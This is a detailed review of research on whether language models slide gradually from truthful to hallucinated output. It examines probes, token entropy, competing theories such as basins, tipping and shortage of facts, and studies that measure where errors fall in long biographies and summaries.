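# Do language models drift gradually from truthful to hallucinated output as their confidence falls?

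## The hypothesis and the terms it needs

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent but false statements, which researchers call hallucinations. Many appear partway through an answer that began correctly. One explanation, gradual drift, is that as the model's confidence falls, its internal state moves bit by bit from a region of mostly true output into a region of mostly invented output. If this is right, a monitor should be able to detect the movement, perhaps early enough to prevent the first false statement.

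Spataru, Hambro and colleagues (2024), in *Know When To Stop*, had Meta's Llama 2 70B write short Wikipedia-style biographies. The one about the actor Matthew Perry begins accurately, with his role as Chandler Bing in *Friends*, his date and place of birth, and his parents' names. By the end it includes two false claims, that he studied at the University of Southern California and that he belonged to the Sigma Chi fraternity. Both claims are related to real facts. Perry had intended to enrol at that university, and the same phrase about the fraternity appears on his father's Wikipedia page. The tone stays even throughout, so a reader gets no warning of the errors. What happened inside the model between the correct claims and the false ones?

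### How a model writes

A model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. *LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026), a review of the mathematics, gives a typical vocabulary size of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens. At each step, the model uses the user's prompt and everything it has written so far to compute a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and starts again.

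Between the text and the probabilities sit the layers, often a few dozen of them. The model turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps several thousand numbers, and each layer adds its own output to that vector. The running sum is the residual stream, and its value for one token at one layer is a hidden state. (Researchers also call these numbers activations.) Part of each layer, the attention mechanism, mixes information between tokens, so the hidden state for the newest token depends on the earlier ones as well. After the last layer the model multiplies the newest token's hidden state by a matrix of learned weights, which gives a score z for every token in the vocabulary. The probability of token i is then

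p_i = exp(z_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(z_j / τ)

where τ, the temperature, is a number that the user sets. At a low temperature the likeliest token nearly always wins the draw. At a high one the less likely tokens get more of a chance.

Appending is the step that matters for drift. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) points out that the hidden states for the prompt depend on context someone else supplied, while later ones depend increasingly on context the model wrote. Once Perry's studies in Southern California are in the text, they are input like any other, and a fraternity is a natural thing to come next. An early error could lead to later ones this way. Krishnamurthy describes hallucination in these terms, as "dynamical drift" into fluent but unsupported text, but this is a description in a review, not a measurement. The feedback loop also does not determine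 how quickly an answer goes wrong, which could happen in one jump as easily as gradually.

### What counts as a hallucination, and where it starts

"Hallucination" has two meanings in the literature. A claim can be false about the world, or it can lack support in a source the model was supposed to use, such as a document it had to summarise. A summary that adds a true fact missing from the document is unsupported but true, while a faithful summary of an inaccurate document is supported but false. *Hallucination Basins* (Cherukuri and Varshney, 2026) uses both meanings. It introduces hallucinations as factually incorrect outputs and later treats a hallucinated token as one with no grounding in the context. A working definition has to cover both, so in this report hallucination means fluent output that is false or that the supplied source does not support. A result about one kind need not apply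 to the other, because what happens inside a model when it loses track of a document may be quite different from what happens when it has no record of a fact, such as where an actor went to college.

The onset is the first hallucinated token, or the first hallucinated claim where researchers check whole claims. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) uses RAGTruth, a collection of model answers to tasks with a supplied source, in which human annotators marked the hallucinated spans. In the training part of the collection, the next token is hallucinated about 0.44% of the time after a supported token and about 91% of the time after a hallucinated one. Hallucinated tokens therefore cluster in short spans. Each token in a span has about a 9% chance of being the last, so a span lasts about eleven tokens on average before the answer returns to supported text.

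That does not look much like a one-way slide. However, drift may be less likely in RAGTruth than in a biography written from memory, because the source stays in the context and could pull the answer back. Binary labels also cannot show a gradual change, since they can only step between zero and one. Evidence for a gradual change has to come from a quantity that takes values in between.

### Confidence, probes and AUROC

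One such quantity is token entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens:

H = −Σ_i p_i ln p_i

If a single token has all the probability, H is zero. An even split between two tokens gives 0.69, and an even split between five gives 1.61. When researchers in this field call a model confident, they usually mean only that the entropy is low or that the chosen token had a high probability, and neither guarantees that the output is true. *Theoretical Foundations and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a wrong fact at low entropy as the worst case, because it can't be detected from the probabilities. High entropy can also be harmless, as at the start of a sentence about Perry's childhood, where dozens of openings would work equally well.

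A probe is a small classifier that predicts from a model's hidden states whether its output is true. To build one, researchers collect hidden states from many true and many false outputs, label them, and fit the classifier. It is usually linear, meaning that it gives each number in the hidden-state vector a weight and adds up the results. Researchers then test it on outputs that weren't used in the fitting. *DRIFT* (Bhatnagar, Sun and colleagues, 2026) uses a lightweight probe on the intermediate layers, on the hypothesis that they encode confidence signals that the final layer loses. The probe adds less than 0.1% to the computation and can produce a score before the model generates an answer.

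Researchers usually grade a detector by its AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen false item as riskier than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect detector gets 1. A high AUROC for a probe means that true and false outputs differ in their activations. It doesn't show whether the difference built up slowly, since a probe could reach the same figure on answers whose hidden states differed from the first word onwards.

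### Two meanings of "trajectory"

The hidden states can be arranged in a grid, with tokens running from left to right and layers from bottom to top. Cherukuri and Varshney use "trajectory" for either one token's path up through the layers or the path of the final hidden state from each generated token to the next. They treat the two views as equivalent and, for simplicity, often analyse a single token's path through the layers.

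The drift hypothesis is about the path across the grid, since the Perry biography went wrong somewhere along a run of sentences. The path up the grid happens inside the computation of one token, and whether it is smooth or jerky has no bearing on how the answer got from the sitcom to the fraternity. "Trajectory" on its own suits the path across tokens, and "layer trajectory" is a safer name for the path up the grid.

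Papers on "drift" are easy to misread because they may describe change across a model's layers rather than along its answer. *Internal Flow Signatures for Self-Checking and Refinement in LLMs* (2026) reports that in question answering, hallucination often appears as a burst of movement within a narrow band of layers, although some hallucinations spread over the later layers and look much like ordinary output. The burst occurs across layers, so it is not evidence of a sudden switch partway through an answer. The DRIFT probe ("Detecting Representational Inconsistencies for Factual Truthfulness") also reads layers and does not track gradual change along the answer. *Harnessing Reasoning Trajectories for Hallucination Detection via Answer-agreement Representation Shaping* (2026) uses "reasoning trajectory" to mean the text a model writes before its final answer, not a path through hidden states.

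### Four claims in one

The idea that a model drifts into hallucination as its confidence falls contains at least four claims:

1. The change is gradual. Over many tokens, the trajectory passes through states that lie between the truthful region and the hallucinatory one.
2. It follows falling confidence. Token entropy rises before the text goes wrong, or along with it.
3. Activations show it. A probe, or some measure of distance between hidden states, can pick up the movement, ideally before the onset.
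4. Intervention can stop it. Someone who acts on the signal gets fewer false statements, for example by ending the answer or by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the activations during generation.

Any of these can fail while others hold, and there are already signs of that in the evidence on gradualness. In *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026), which aligns 1,136 hallucinated spans by their first token, average token entropy jumps at the onset from 1.18 to 1.66, roughly the difference between an even choice among three tokens and an even choice among five. The score of a trained detector instead climbs steadily, from 0.45 before the onset to 0.65 at position 20. This steady climb is probably weaker evidence of gradual drift than it looks, because the detector is a recurrent network, which carries information from token to token. Its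 rising score may only reflect accumulating evidence of a change that had already happened.

A model can also hallucinate without losing confidence. *CrossHallu* (2026), a comparison of hallucination signals across languages and domains, finds that hallucinations in some models go with lower confidence in the chosen tokens. In others, confident errors are more common than uncertain ones, and for the Qwen2.5 models it finds no link between hallucination and reduced confidence. A monitor that relied on falling confidence would miss many errors in models like these, even if their hidden states did shift gradually.

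A probe can also read a model's state without providing a way to control it. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) covers seven models of 117 million to 7 billion parameters (the learned numbers that make up a model). Its probes identified hallucination at better than chance, but steering along the directions they had found did not correct it. Simpler measures of output confidence were better than the probes at detection in every model above 410 million parameters, although the probes gave a signal before the model had produced any output token. Spataru and colleagues raised the accuracy of their biographies without a probe, just by ending them sooner.

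### The rival accounts

The timing of those probes is awkward for gradual drift. A signal that exists before the first word cannot have built up over the course of the answer, though it could still be only the starting point of a later slide. Three other accounts compete with drift:

- Abrupt switch: the answer is on course until the model draws one particular token, and that token sends the rest the wrong way.
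- Prompt commitment: the hidden states at the end of the prompt already settle, or nearly settle, whether the answer will be true.
- Shortage of facts: the model has only a few facts about the subject, uses them early, and fills the remaining space with plausible guesses, with no special change of internal state.

The listed accounts can overlap. Akarlar (2026), in *Hallucination as Trajectory Commitment*, argues for both a switch and an early commitment, based on experiments with a model of 1.5 billion parameters. Repeated runs of the same prompt split into true and false versions almost at once, yet the hidden states before any output predicted how often each prompt would go wrong, with a correlation of 0.776. Both findings can be true if the prompt sets the odds and the first draw decides the individual run. A shortage of facts seems the natural explanation for another Llama 2 biography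 in *Know When To Stop*, about a sportsman named Steve Cummins, where one correct fact is followed by invented ones about his career, leaving hardly any room for a gradual drift.

An answer that starts true and ends false is consistent with all of these accounts, including drift, so the Perry biography alone cannot distinguish between them. Evidence from many long answers cannot do so either if it shows only that later claims are less accurate than earlier ones.

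### How often leading models answer wrongly

Which of these accounts is right matters in practice, because a warning system built to detect gradual drift would be of little use against a sudden jump, and current models still give wrong answers when they lack the right ones. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall for Artificial Analysis, a company that evaluates AI models. The original version had 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines the test's "hallucination rate" as the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and questions not attempted.

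On that measure OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the two or three strongest models available, had a rate of 59% at its maximum effort setting in November 2026, according to Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). The rate is a share of the questions a model didn't get right, not of all its answers. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had a rate of 11% in Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026), and since it got 58% of all the questions right, its wrong answers come to less than 5% of the whole test. Astra recalls more facts than Carbon, so the reason it guesses so much more often cannot be ignorance and is presumably its developers' training choices.

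The benchmark scores answers to separate questions and does not show what happens inside a model as it produces a wrong answer. Researchers need the model's hidden states to study that. OpenAI does not give outsiders access to the hidden states of its leading models, so most experiments on drift use models with downloadable weights, many of them no bigger than the ones in *Detection Without Correction*.

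## What the theories predict

To help answer this question, a theory has to predict whether a model's hidden states change gradually, abruptly or hardly at all around the first false token in a single run, and whether token entropy rises there. Few of the published theories are stated in these terms, so for most of them readers have to derive the predictions from the equations.

### Errors that nothing corrects

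Krishnamurthy attributes drift to autoregression, the feedback of a model's output into its input. In this account, drift starts when the model samples an unlikely token that still fits the sentence. The layers then neither move the hidden state back towards a factual course nor push it further away, which Krishnamurthy calls "approximately neutral" propagation.

A toy version with one number makes the claim easier to examine. Let d_t be the distance from the truthful course after token t, and let e_t be any new error:

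d_{t+1} = a·d_t + e_t

If each token multiplies an existing error by a factor a of 0.8, an error of size 1 shrinks to about 0.1 after ten tokens. If a is 1.2, it grows to about 6. Neutral propagation means that a is close to 1, so the error stays near 1. By itself, this produces a lasting offset rather than a gradual drift. Drift requires new errors to keep arriving. If those errors point in random directions, they partly cancel, so a hundred of them move the output only about ten times as far as one. The review doesn't establish which of these happens.

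On this account, one token has a low probability, but the false text after it can be as fluent and probable as any other text, so confidence doesn't have to keep falling.

Unlucky draws can't fully explain hallucination, however. Models also hallucinate under greedy decoding, where they always pick the most likely token and so never make an unlucky draw. *From Loops to Oops* (Ivgi, Yoran and colleagues, 2024) used greedy decoding for most of its experiments and still found many false facts. The theory also has trouble explaining why the short hallucinated spans in RAGTruth are followed by supported text. But the models had a source document for those answers, so a fairer test is whether they also recover when answering from memory.

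### Hallucination basins

Cherukuri and Varshney start from the hidden states a model produces when it has almost nothing to go on. They feed it 1,000 uninformative inputs, such as empty strings or the single word "Hello", and average the hidden states at each layer. The average at layer ℓ is the reference state μ_ℓ. A hallucination basin is a ball of radius r around it, with two properties:

- Attraction: a state that enters the ball stays inside it in the following layers.
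- Insensitivity: states inside the ball lead to the same output probabilities whatever the input was.

Their main theorem describes how states become trapped in a basin around the reference state. If each layer in a block multiplies a state's distance from the reference state by at most α < 1, then a state that enters the basin is within α^k·r of the reference state after k layers, where r is the basin's radius. With α = 0.9, ten layers cut the maximum distance to about 35% of the radius. Whether the theorem applies to real models depends mainly on whether their layers contract this way.

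A further theorem tries to get the contraction from near-uniform attention, in which a token attends about equally to everything before it and picks out nothing in particular. The proof arrives at

α = L_N (1 + L_A + L_F)

where L_N is the most that the layer's normalisation step can stretch a difference between two states, and L_A and L_F are the same for its attention and feedforward parts. Cherukuri and Varshney assume that L_N is below 1. That isn't enough. With L_N = 0.8 and the other two at 0.2, α comes to 1.12, and the bound allows states to spread apart. They then choose the radius and the attention threshold so that α falls below 1, which comes close to assuming the result.

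The theorem has a bigger gap on the question of drift, because it follows one token up through the layers, and the next token starts again from the bottom with its own embedding. If token 50 is trapped, that doesn't mean token 51 will be. To apply the theorem to drift, someone would have to show that a trapped token tends to produce a next token that also falls into the basin. Akarlar does use the word "basin" for movement across tokens, because swapping activations between runs spoiled true answers far more often than it repaired false ones.

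If the theory carries over to tokens, a run should come within a fixed distance of the reference state near the onset and stay there. The theory leaves open whether it gets there slowly or in one jump. Read literally, the theory implies that entropy should jump, because the probabilities inside the basin are those that follow an input like "Hello", after which almost anything could come next. But the false claims in the Matthew Perry biography were close to the truth and built from real facts about him and his father, which a state that ignored its input could hardly have produced.

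### How many answers are right

The theory also gives a role to the number of valid answers, |A|. This is one for a factual question and unlimited for a summary. For questions that invite a popular misconception, Cherukuri and Varshney put it at roughly two to five. They expect false answers to factual questions to collapse into a tight cluster while true ones stay spread out. In summarisation both should spread. Their measure is a ratio,

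ρ = (variance of true states) / (variance of hallucinated states)

and their theorem states that ρ ≥ C·log₂(|A| + 1), where C is a constant. The proof assumes that true states need at least log₂(|A| + 1) dimensions to keep the valid answers apart, with some minimum variance in each, and that hallucinated states stay close to a reference point.

This bound rises with the number of valid answers, but the measured ratios fall. For the smallest Llama model, with about a billion parameters, ρ was 4.55 and 10.00 on two sets of factual questions and 1.45 on summaries. For Gemma-2B, it was 1.82 on factual questions and 1.01 on summaries. The inequality can still hold if C is much smaller for summaries, but then the lower ratios would be explained by C rather than by the number of answers.

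The pattern also does not hold consistently across model sizes. Cherukuri and Varshney tested how well the distance to the true and false clusters separates the two kinds of answer. On HaluEval's factual questions, the AUROC was about 0.98 for three models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, but 0.571 for Llama 3.1 8B. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, it rose from between 0.6 and 0.8 in the small models to 0.944 in the 8B model, although the theory predicts that misconceptions are the hard case. The highest scores may also have little to do with hallucination. On MuSiQue, a set of multi-step questions, three models reached 1.000 at layer 1 or 3. The prompt template for that task includes the candidate answer, so a separation that early could easily come from the wording of the answers.

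For misconceptions, the theory predicts several basins, one for each popular error. The proof assumes that the hallucinated states already form separate clusters and assigns each state to its nearest centre. Any set of distinct points divides a space this way, so the theorem can't show that the clusters exist.

### Slow inside, sudden outside

Two physicists, Neil Johnson and Frank Yingjie Huo, have a theory on which the hidden state can move gradually while the text changes all at once. Johnson and Huo (2026), in *Competition for attention predicts good-to-bad tipping in AI*, give the simpler version. Outputs are either good (B), such as "the Earth is round", or bad (D), such as "the Earth is flat", and an average vector stands for each group. Attention blends everything in the context into a single vector c. The next output is whichever of B and D has the larger dot product with c, so it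 depends on the sign of

x = c · (D − B)

The output is good when x is negative and bad when x is positive. Each good output is added to the context and changes the blend. If B's dot product with D is larger than B's dot product with itself, which can happen when D is longer than B, every good output raises x.

Their illustration uses two-component vectors: A = (0.4, −0.3) for neutral content such as the question, B = (0.8, 0) for good output and D = (0.9, 0.5) for bad output. The conversation is A, C, C, A, where C = (−0.2, −0.2) is some other content, and the attention scale is 1. At successive steps x is −0.114, −0.056, −0.025, −0.005 and +0.008, and the output is B four times and then D. The bad output would seem sudden to someone reading the text, but a plot of x would have shown it approaching from the start. The process involves no randomness, so this can happen under greedy decoding.

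*Many-body Tipping Dynamics of ChatGPT-like AIs* (Huo and Johnson, 2026) extends the theory to many layers and tests it on seven models with 124 million to 12 billion parameters. In 19 of 21 cases, the theory correctly predicted, with no fitted parameters, whether a model would tip into bad output immediately or after a delay.

This is weaker support for a gradual approach than it seems. In Johnson and Huo's earlier test, a rule that always guessed "immediate" would have been right in 13 of 18 cases, and when the tip is immediate there is no approach to observe. The geometry also failed on negation, placing sentences like "The Earth is not flat" with the flat-Earth outputs. A measure that groups a claim with its denial is tracking topic more than truth. The measure also requires B and D in advance, and it is hard to see what the average vector of all false statements about Matthew Perry would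 be.

With only two options, the softmax formula gives D a probability of 1/(1 + e^(−x/τ)). The theory therefore predicts that entropy will rise as x approaches zero, peak at 0.69 nats at the boundary, and fall once the run is well past it. A hidden state that stayed still and then jumped across the boundary would count against the theory, as would entropy that stayed high long after the switch.

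*Blink of an eye* (2025) comes closest to giving a formal basis for an abrupt switch with no gradual approach. It presents a theory of "critical windows", short stretches of a few sampling steps in which some feature of the final output appears, and it covers image generators as well as language models. To look for such a window in a biography, a researcher could cut the text off after each token, have the model finish it many times, and count how many endings contain the false claim. If the switch is abrupt, that share should jump within a few tokens. A rise spread over a hundred tokens would be evidence for drift. Entropy can't be near zero throughout the window, since more than one continuation must be plausible there.

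### Smooth and rough trajectories

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026) propose in *Trust in One Round* that a model's hidden state follows a smooth path when the model is confident and an irregular one when it is uncertain. When the next-token probabilities are sharply peaked and attention is stable, they argue, the hidden state changes little from one token to the next. Under uncertainty, small differences in attention or probability lead to large differences in the next state. They measure this with 70 numbers per answer, including the average and variance of the step length ‖h_t − h_{t−1}‖ and the strength of slow oscillations along the sequence. On this account, steps should become longer and more erratic near the onset of hallucination, while entropy rises.

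However, a run that drifted slowly and steadily from the truthful region into the hallucinatory one would have a very smooth trajectory, so on this theory it would look confident. Evidence of roughness at the onset of hallucination would therefore favour some kind of breakdown over a gradual drift.

So far this method has produced little evidence of either. The answers came from GPT-4o, a closed model, so Yang and colleagues ran the finished text through BERT, a different and much smaller model, and used its hidden states instead. They argue that much of the irregularity comes from the text itself, and they leave a comparison with the generating model's own trajectories to future work. BERT also processes text in both directions, so its state at an early token already reflects later ones and can't show what was happening before the onset. The 70 numbers alone gave AUROCs of 0.573, 0.460 and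 0.543 on three datasets, close to guessing. Adding a standard sentence embedding raised two of these to about 0.68, but the embedding alone scored practically the same.

### Running out of facts

Ivgi and colleagues see hallucination as one of several behaviours a model falls back on when it is uncertain how to continue. They asked models to list more items than there were correct answers, such as 25 colours in the Olympic rings, which have five. Across 95 questions, the 12-billion-parameter Pythia model almost always gave correct items first, then invented ones, and then repeated itself. This order appeared far more consistently than chance would predict in every model and dataset they tested.

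Stronger models got further up this scale. Small Pythia models mostly repeated themselves, while larger ones made things up. In questions about a made-up person, invented items rose from about 15% of answers in models below a billion parameters to over 30% in larger ones. The larger models also invented more when the prompt named no number, so the artificial demand for 25 items wasn't the only cause.

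This fits a shortage of facts very well, because no true items remain once the model has listed the five colours. Entropy might not reveal the change. Ivgi and colleagues suggest that once a model has settled on a fallback, it may give certain tokens high scores, so the probabilities no longer reflect its uncertainty. Evidence against this explanation would be a model that invents items while it still knows true ones, which a researcher could check by asking for the missing items separately.

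A model might also start with too little usable information. In *From Noise to Narrative*, Suresh, Joseph and colleagues (2025) used sparse autoencoders, networks that break a hidden state into a small number of active "concepts" from a large learned set. When they shuffled the words of a text so that it made less sense, more concepts became active, by as many as 81 on average in one layer of a small Pythia model.

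They then had Gemma 2B-IT summarise 1,006 articles and tried to predict how unfaithful each summary would be, using only the concepts active while the model read the article. The concepts active at layer 11 explained about 27% of the variation in unseen cases, and 73% of the time they identified which summaries would score above the median. This is good evidence that some of the risk exists before the first word, but most of the variation could come from later events or from noise in the scoring. Strict prompt commitment predicts that a probe does about as well before the first token as it does later, so a probe that improved greatly just before the onset would count against it.

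### The predictions side by side

| Account | Hidden states near the onset | Token entropy | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected errors | Leave the truthful course at an unlikely token and don't return | High or normal at that token, then normal | Answers from memory that recover unaided |
| Basins | Come close to the reference state and stay there | Jumps, on a literal reading | False runs no closer to the reference state than true ones |
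| Tipping | Move step by step to a boundary and cross it | Peaks at the crossing, then falls | No movement before the switch |
| Critical window | No definite prediction | Above zero in the window | Odds of a false ending that creep up over many tokens |
| Rough trajectory | Longer, more erratic steps | Rises and fluctuates | False passages as smooth as true ones |
| Shortage of facts | No special change | May stay low | Invented items while true ones remain |
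| Prompt commitment | Already different before the first token | No change needed | A probe that improves greatly just before the onset |

Only the tipping theory clearly predicts gradual movement before the first false token. Uncorrected errors can also produce a gradual drift, but mostly after an error has already occurred. Observing the hidden state move before the text changes would help distinguish the theories more than a rise in entropy at the onset, which would fit several of them.

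### Why averages can't settle it

Most of these predictions are about single runs, but researchers usually plot averages over many runs, and an average can fall gradually even when no single run does. Suppose a model writes ten answers of ten sentences each. The first answer is false from its first sentence onwards, the second is true for one sentence and false from then on, and so on up to the tenth, which is true for nine sentences. No answer contains a half-true sentence or any other intermediate stage, but the share of true sentences falls in a straight line from 90% at the first position to zero at the tenth.

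If answers never recover after switching from true to false, the average accuracy at a position is the share of answers that haven't switched yet. The curve shows where the switches happen, but not how long each one takes. For example, a constant 5% risk of a sudden switch at each sentence would leave about 60% of answers true after ten sentences and 36% after twenty, so the average would decline gradually even though each switch was sudden.

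A gradual change in activations averaged over many answers doesn't show that any single answer changed gradually. Suppose a probe's score jumps from 0 to 1 in each of ten answers, at a different sentence each time. If one answer switches at each sentence, the average score rises by a tenth per sentence, exactly as it would if all ten hidden states had changed gradually together. A sharp change in the average at one position is more informative, because ten gradual changes can't produce it, so at least some of the answers must have changed sharply there.

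Even a curve from a single run can mislead if the measure is cumulative. Ivgi and colleagues conclude that the shift towards repetitive text is continuous, partly because the number of different tokens divided by the length of the text falls steadily as a biography goes on. But this ratio would also fall smoothly if a model wrote 100 different tokens and then abruptly started repeating them word for word. It would be 1 at token 100, 0.8 at token 125 and 0.5 at token 200.

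A gradual average therefore cannot show gradual change within a run. That takes measurements from individual runs, made afresh at each token or sentence.

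## Where errors fall in long answers

Most of the evidence for drift comes from finished text. Researchers split a long answer into atomic facts, which are short statements that a reader can check one at a time. They mark each fact as true or false and look at the order in which true and false facts appear. Spataru and colleagues were the first to measure that order within single answers. They generated 500 biographies with Llama 2, then used the model's chat version to split the text into facts and check them against Wikipedia.

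The basic observation is a little older. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, paid people to check biographies from three commercial systems, and in all three the later facts were less often right. One of the systems, PerplexityAI, uses a search engine, so having sources to hand didn't prevent the decline. Min and colleagues suggested two causes: training data repeats basic facts such as nationality and profession more often, and early errors lead to later ones. (An experiment in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (2025) counts against the second as the main cause.)

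### The semantic drift score

The semantic drift score measures how well a single cut divides an answer into a true part and a false part. Let N be the number of facts, and let s_i be 1 if fact i is true and 0 if it is false. For a cut after fact k, take the share of facts before the cut that are true and the share after it that are false, and average the two. The score is the highest average that any cut achieves:

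SD_m = max over k of ½ · [ (1/k) Σ_{i≤k} s_i + (1/(N−k)) Σ_{i>k} (1 − s_i) ], with m ≤ k ≤ N − m

Here m is the minimum number of facts allowed on each side of the split, and the k that gives the highest score is the drift point. An answer whose true facts all come before its false ones scores 1. Spataru and colleagues expected an answer with true and false facts in no particular order to score about 0.5.

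The 500 biographies averaged 0.78. In 37% of them, the drift point fell within the first 10% of the facts, or after at most four facts in a typical biography of 47. Only 34 biographies had ten or more true facts before the first false one, so the Matthew Perry biography, with its long accurate opening, is unusual. Many of the others went wrong so early that there was little room for a gradual decline.

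The checker also counts true statements as false when they are off the subject, such as "Mariah Carey is a singer" in a biography of the rapper Iggy Azalea.

### How easily a high score arises

Because the score is calculated at the best cut, an answer with no drift can still score high. Suppose ten facts alternate between true and false, starting with true. With m = 1, the best cut comes after the first fact. That fact is true and five of the nine after it are false, so the score is (1 + 5/9)/2, or 0.78, which is also the average for the 500 biographies. With m = 3, the best cut leaves two true facts out of three on the left and four false ones out of seven on the right, and the score drops to 0.62.

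Longer answers have the same problem. About 45% of the facts in the biographies were true, which is 21 in a biography of 47 facts. With m = 1, such a biography scores at least 0.78 whenever its first fact is true, regardless of the order of the other 46. The first fact is often very easy to get right; one of the atomic facts in the Azalea example is that she was born. Raising m to 3 does not help much, since three true facts at the start are enough for a score of 0.80.

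A raw score therefore means little without a comparison to the scores that chance would produce. A permutation test makes this comparison by shuffling the facts of a biography many times and counting how often the shuffled version scores at least as high as the original. In the 47-fact example, a random shuffle puts a true fact first 45% of the time, so a score of 0.78 with m = 1 would be no evidence of order. The first three facts are all true in about 8% of shuffles.

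Spataru and colleagues shuffled the facts 1,000 times in each biography that scored 0.75 or more, and concluded that the order was significant in just over 40% of the 500 biographies. Their main text puts the average probability of such a score by chance below 0.02, while their appendix puts it below 0.02%, a hundred times smaller. Even the larger figure is low. Testing only the high scorers makes the result look stronger, but probably not by enough to explain it, because the top 40% would have had an average probability of roughly 0.2 if the facts in all the biographies had come in random order. So the true-first order is real in a large minority of the biographies, but the researchers did not test the rest.

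The location of the drift point is less reliable. A share calculated from one or two facts is often extreme, so the best cut tends to land near one end of the answer. The drift points in the biographies did cluster at both ends, more so at the beginning. When most facts are false, the formula gives higher scores to cuts near the beginning. In the 47-fact example, cutting off a true first fact scores 0.78, while cutting off a false last fact scores 0.73. The peak at the beginning remained when Spataru and colleagues required more facts on each side, so it can't all be an artefact, but 37% is probably too high.

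### On either side of the drift point

About 82% of the facts before the drift point were true, compared with about a third after it. Because most of each biography came after the drift point, that part still contained 58% of all the true facts. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the model permanently enters a state where it only makes things up.

A gradual decline and a sudden drop can also produce the same score. If the chance of a true fact falls in a straight line from 100% at the start to zero at the end, every possible cut gives an average of 0.75. A sudden fall from 80% to 30% halfway through also gives 0.75. In a real answer, random variation in individual facts would raise the best cut's score somewhat in both cases. A score near 1 would be more informative, since only a clean switch produces it, but most of the biographies scored well below that.

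The labels don't show the hidden states either, but a shortage of facts would explain quite well how the scores varied with people's fame. The scores formed a single hump for very well-known people, but began to split into a high group and a low group for obscure ones. Spataru and colleagues suggest that with an obscure person, the model either gets a few facts right and then drifts, or has such unclear knowledge that it mixes true and false facts from the start.

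### Confidence in the same texts

If falling confidence caused errors, sentences with high token entropy should have been less accurate. Spataru and colleagues checked this on 4,516 sentences from the biographies. Average entropy, the variance of the entropy and the probability of the whole sentence all had little correlation with accuracy, and averaging each measure over five samples of the sentence didn't strengthen it. This is evidence against the second of the drift hypothesis's four claims, but it isn't conclusive, because an average over a sentence could hide a spike in entropy at the one token that matters, such as a year or the name of a college.

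Disagreement between samples correlated more strongly with accuracy. For this measure, the model writes several new biographies of the same person. For each sentence in the original, a program finds the most similar sentence in each new biography, averages the similarities and subtracts the result from 1. With three new biographies, the correlation with accuracy was −0.41, which accounts for about 17% of the variation in accuracy.

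Part of the negative correlation could come from differences between the people described. The model's first sentences disagreed most for the least popular subjects, and its biographies of them are also less accurate. The correlation could therefore be negative even if disagreement never rose within any single biography.

Confidence also does poorly at identifying errors within single answers, which is the more relevant comparison. Amit, Galil and El-Yaniv (2026), in *Evaluating LLM Uncertainty in Long-Form Generation Using Deterministic Ground Truth*, tested more than 50 models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro, on long tasks with exactly one right answer, such as multiplying matrices or predicting a program's output. When they ranked the items inside one answer by the model's confidence, many models had an AUROC between 0.45 and 0.7, and some were no better than guessing. Confidence worked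 better for whole lines than for single items, at least when the ranking pooled lines from different answers. However, a high score on a pooled ranking can come just from telling easy problems from hard ones.

### Long tasks with exact answers

The models in this test were also more accurate early in an answer than late. When 15% of the earlier items were wrong, later items were right only about half the time. One task was to write the complement of a DNA sequence, replacing A with T, C with G and vice versa. The rule is the same for every letter, so a model can't run out of facts, yet on average only 38% of the letters were right.

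However, the scoring may exaggerate how long errors persist. Amit and colleagues compared each item with the correct item at the same position. If a model skips one letter of DNA, every later letter moves up one place. The model then gets only about one in four right, by luck, so a single slip looks like a permanent collapse. Amit and colleagues also tried a more flexible alignment, which changed the results on some tasks, but they kept the strict version because they considered it more realistic.

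### The ends of summaries

In a summary the model has the facts in front of it, and errors still tend to gather near the end. Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, had four models summarise documents of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, at up to 30% of the original length. They cut each summary into five equal parts and scored how well the document supported the facts in each part, from 0 to 1. The average scores for two of the models on Wikipedia articles were:

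| Model and article length | Part 1 | Part 2 | Part 3 | Part 4 | Part 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 8,000 tokens | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| Mistral 7B, 8,000 tokens | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 |
| Mistral 7B, 2,000 tokens | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 |

Llama's last part scored 3 to 12 points below the average of the other four at every article length. Mistral often scored worst at the beginning. Both models write one token after another, so a decline towards the end is common but not an inevitable result of writing that way.

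The measure may score endings too low. It compares each fact with one sentence of the document at a time and keeps the best match, so a closing sentence that combines several paragraphs could get a low score even though the document supports it. But Yang and colleagues found that scores for human-written news summaries dipped in the middle and recovered at the end, which suggests that endings don't always score badly.

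In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models for bullet-point summaries of up to ten news articles or conversations on a given subtopic. Later points were less accurate overall, although accuracy rose over the first three because models often opened with general remarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to finish with one or two "takeaway" points. When Belem and colleagues read more than 700 points themselves, they found fabrication in at most 9% of any model's errors on the news articles. Far more of the errors were points that were too general, redundant or off the subtopic. Automatic scoring would still count these as hallucinations, but a bland closing remark is poor evidence that a model has entered a hallucinatory state.

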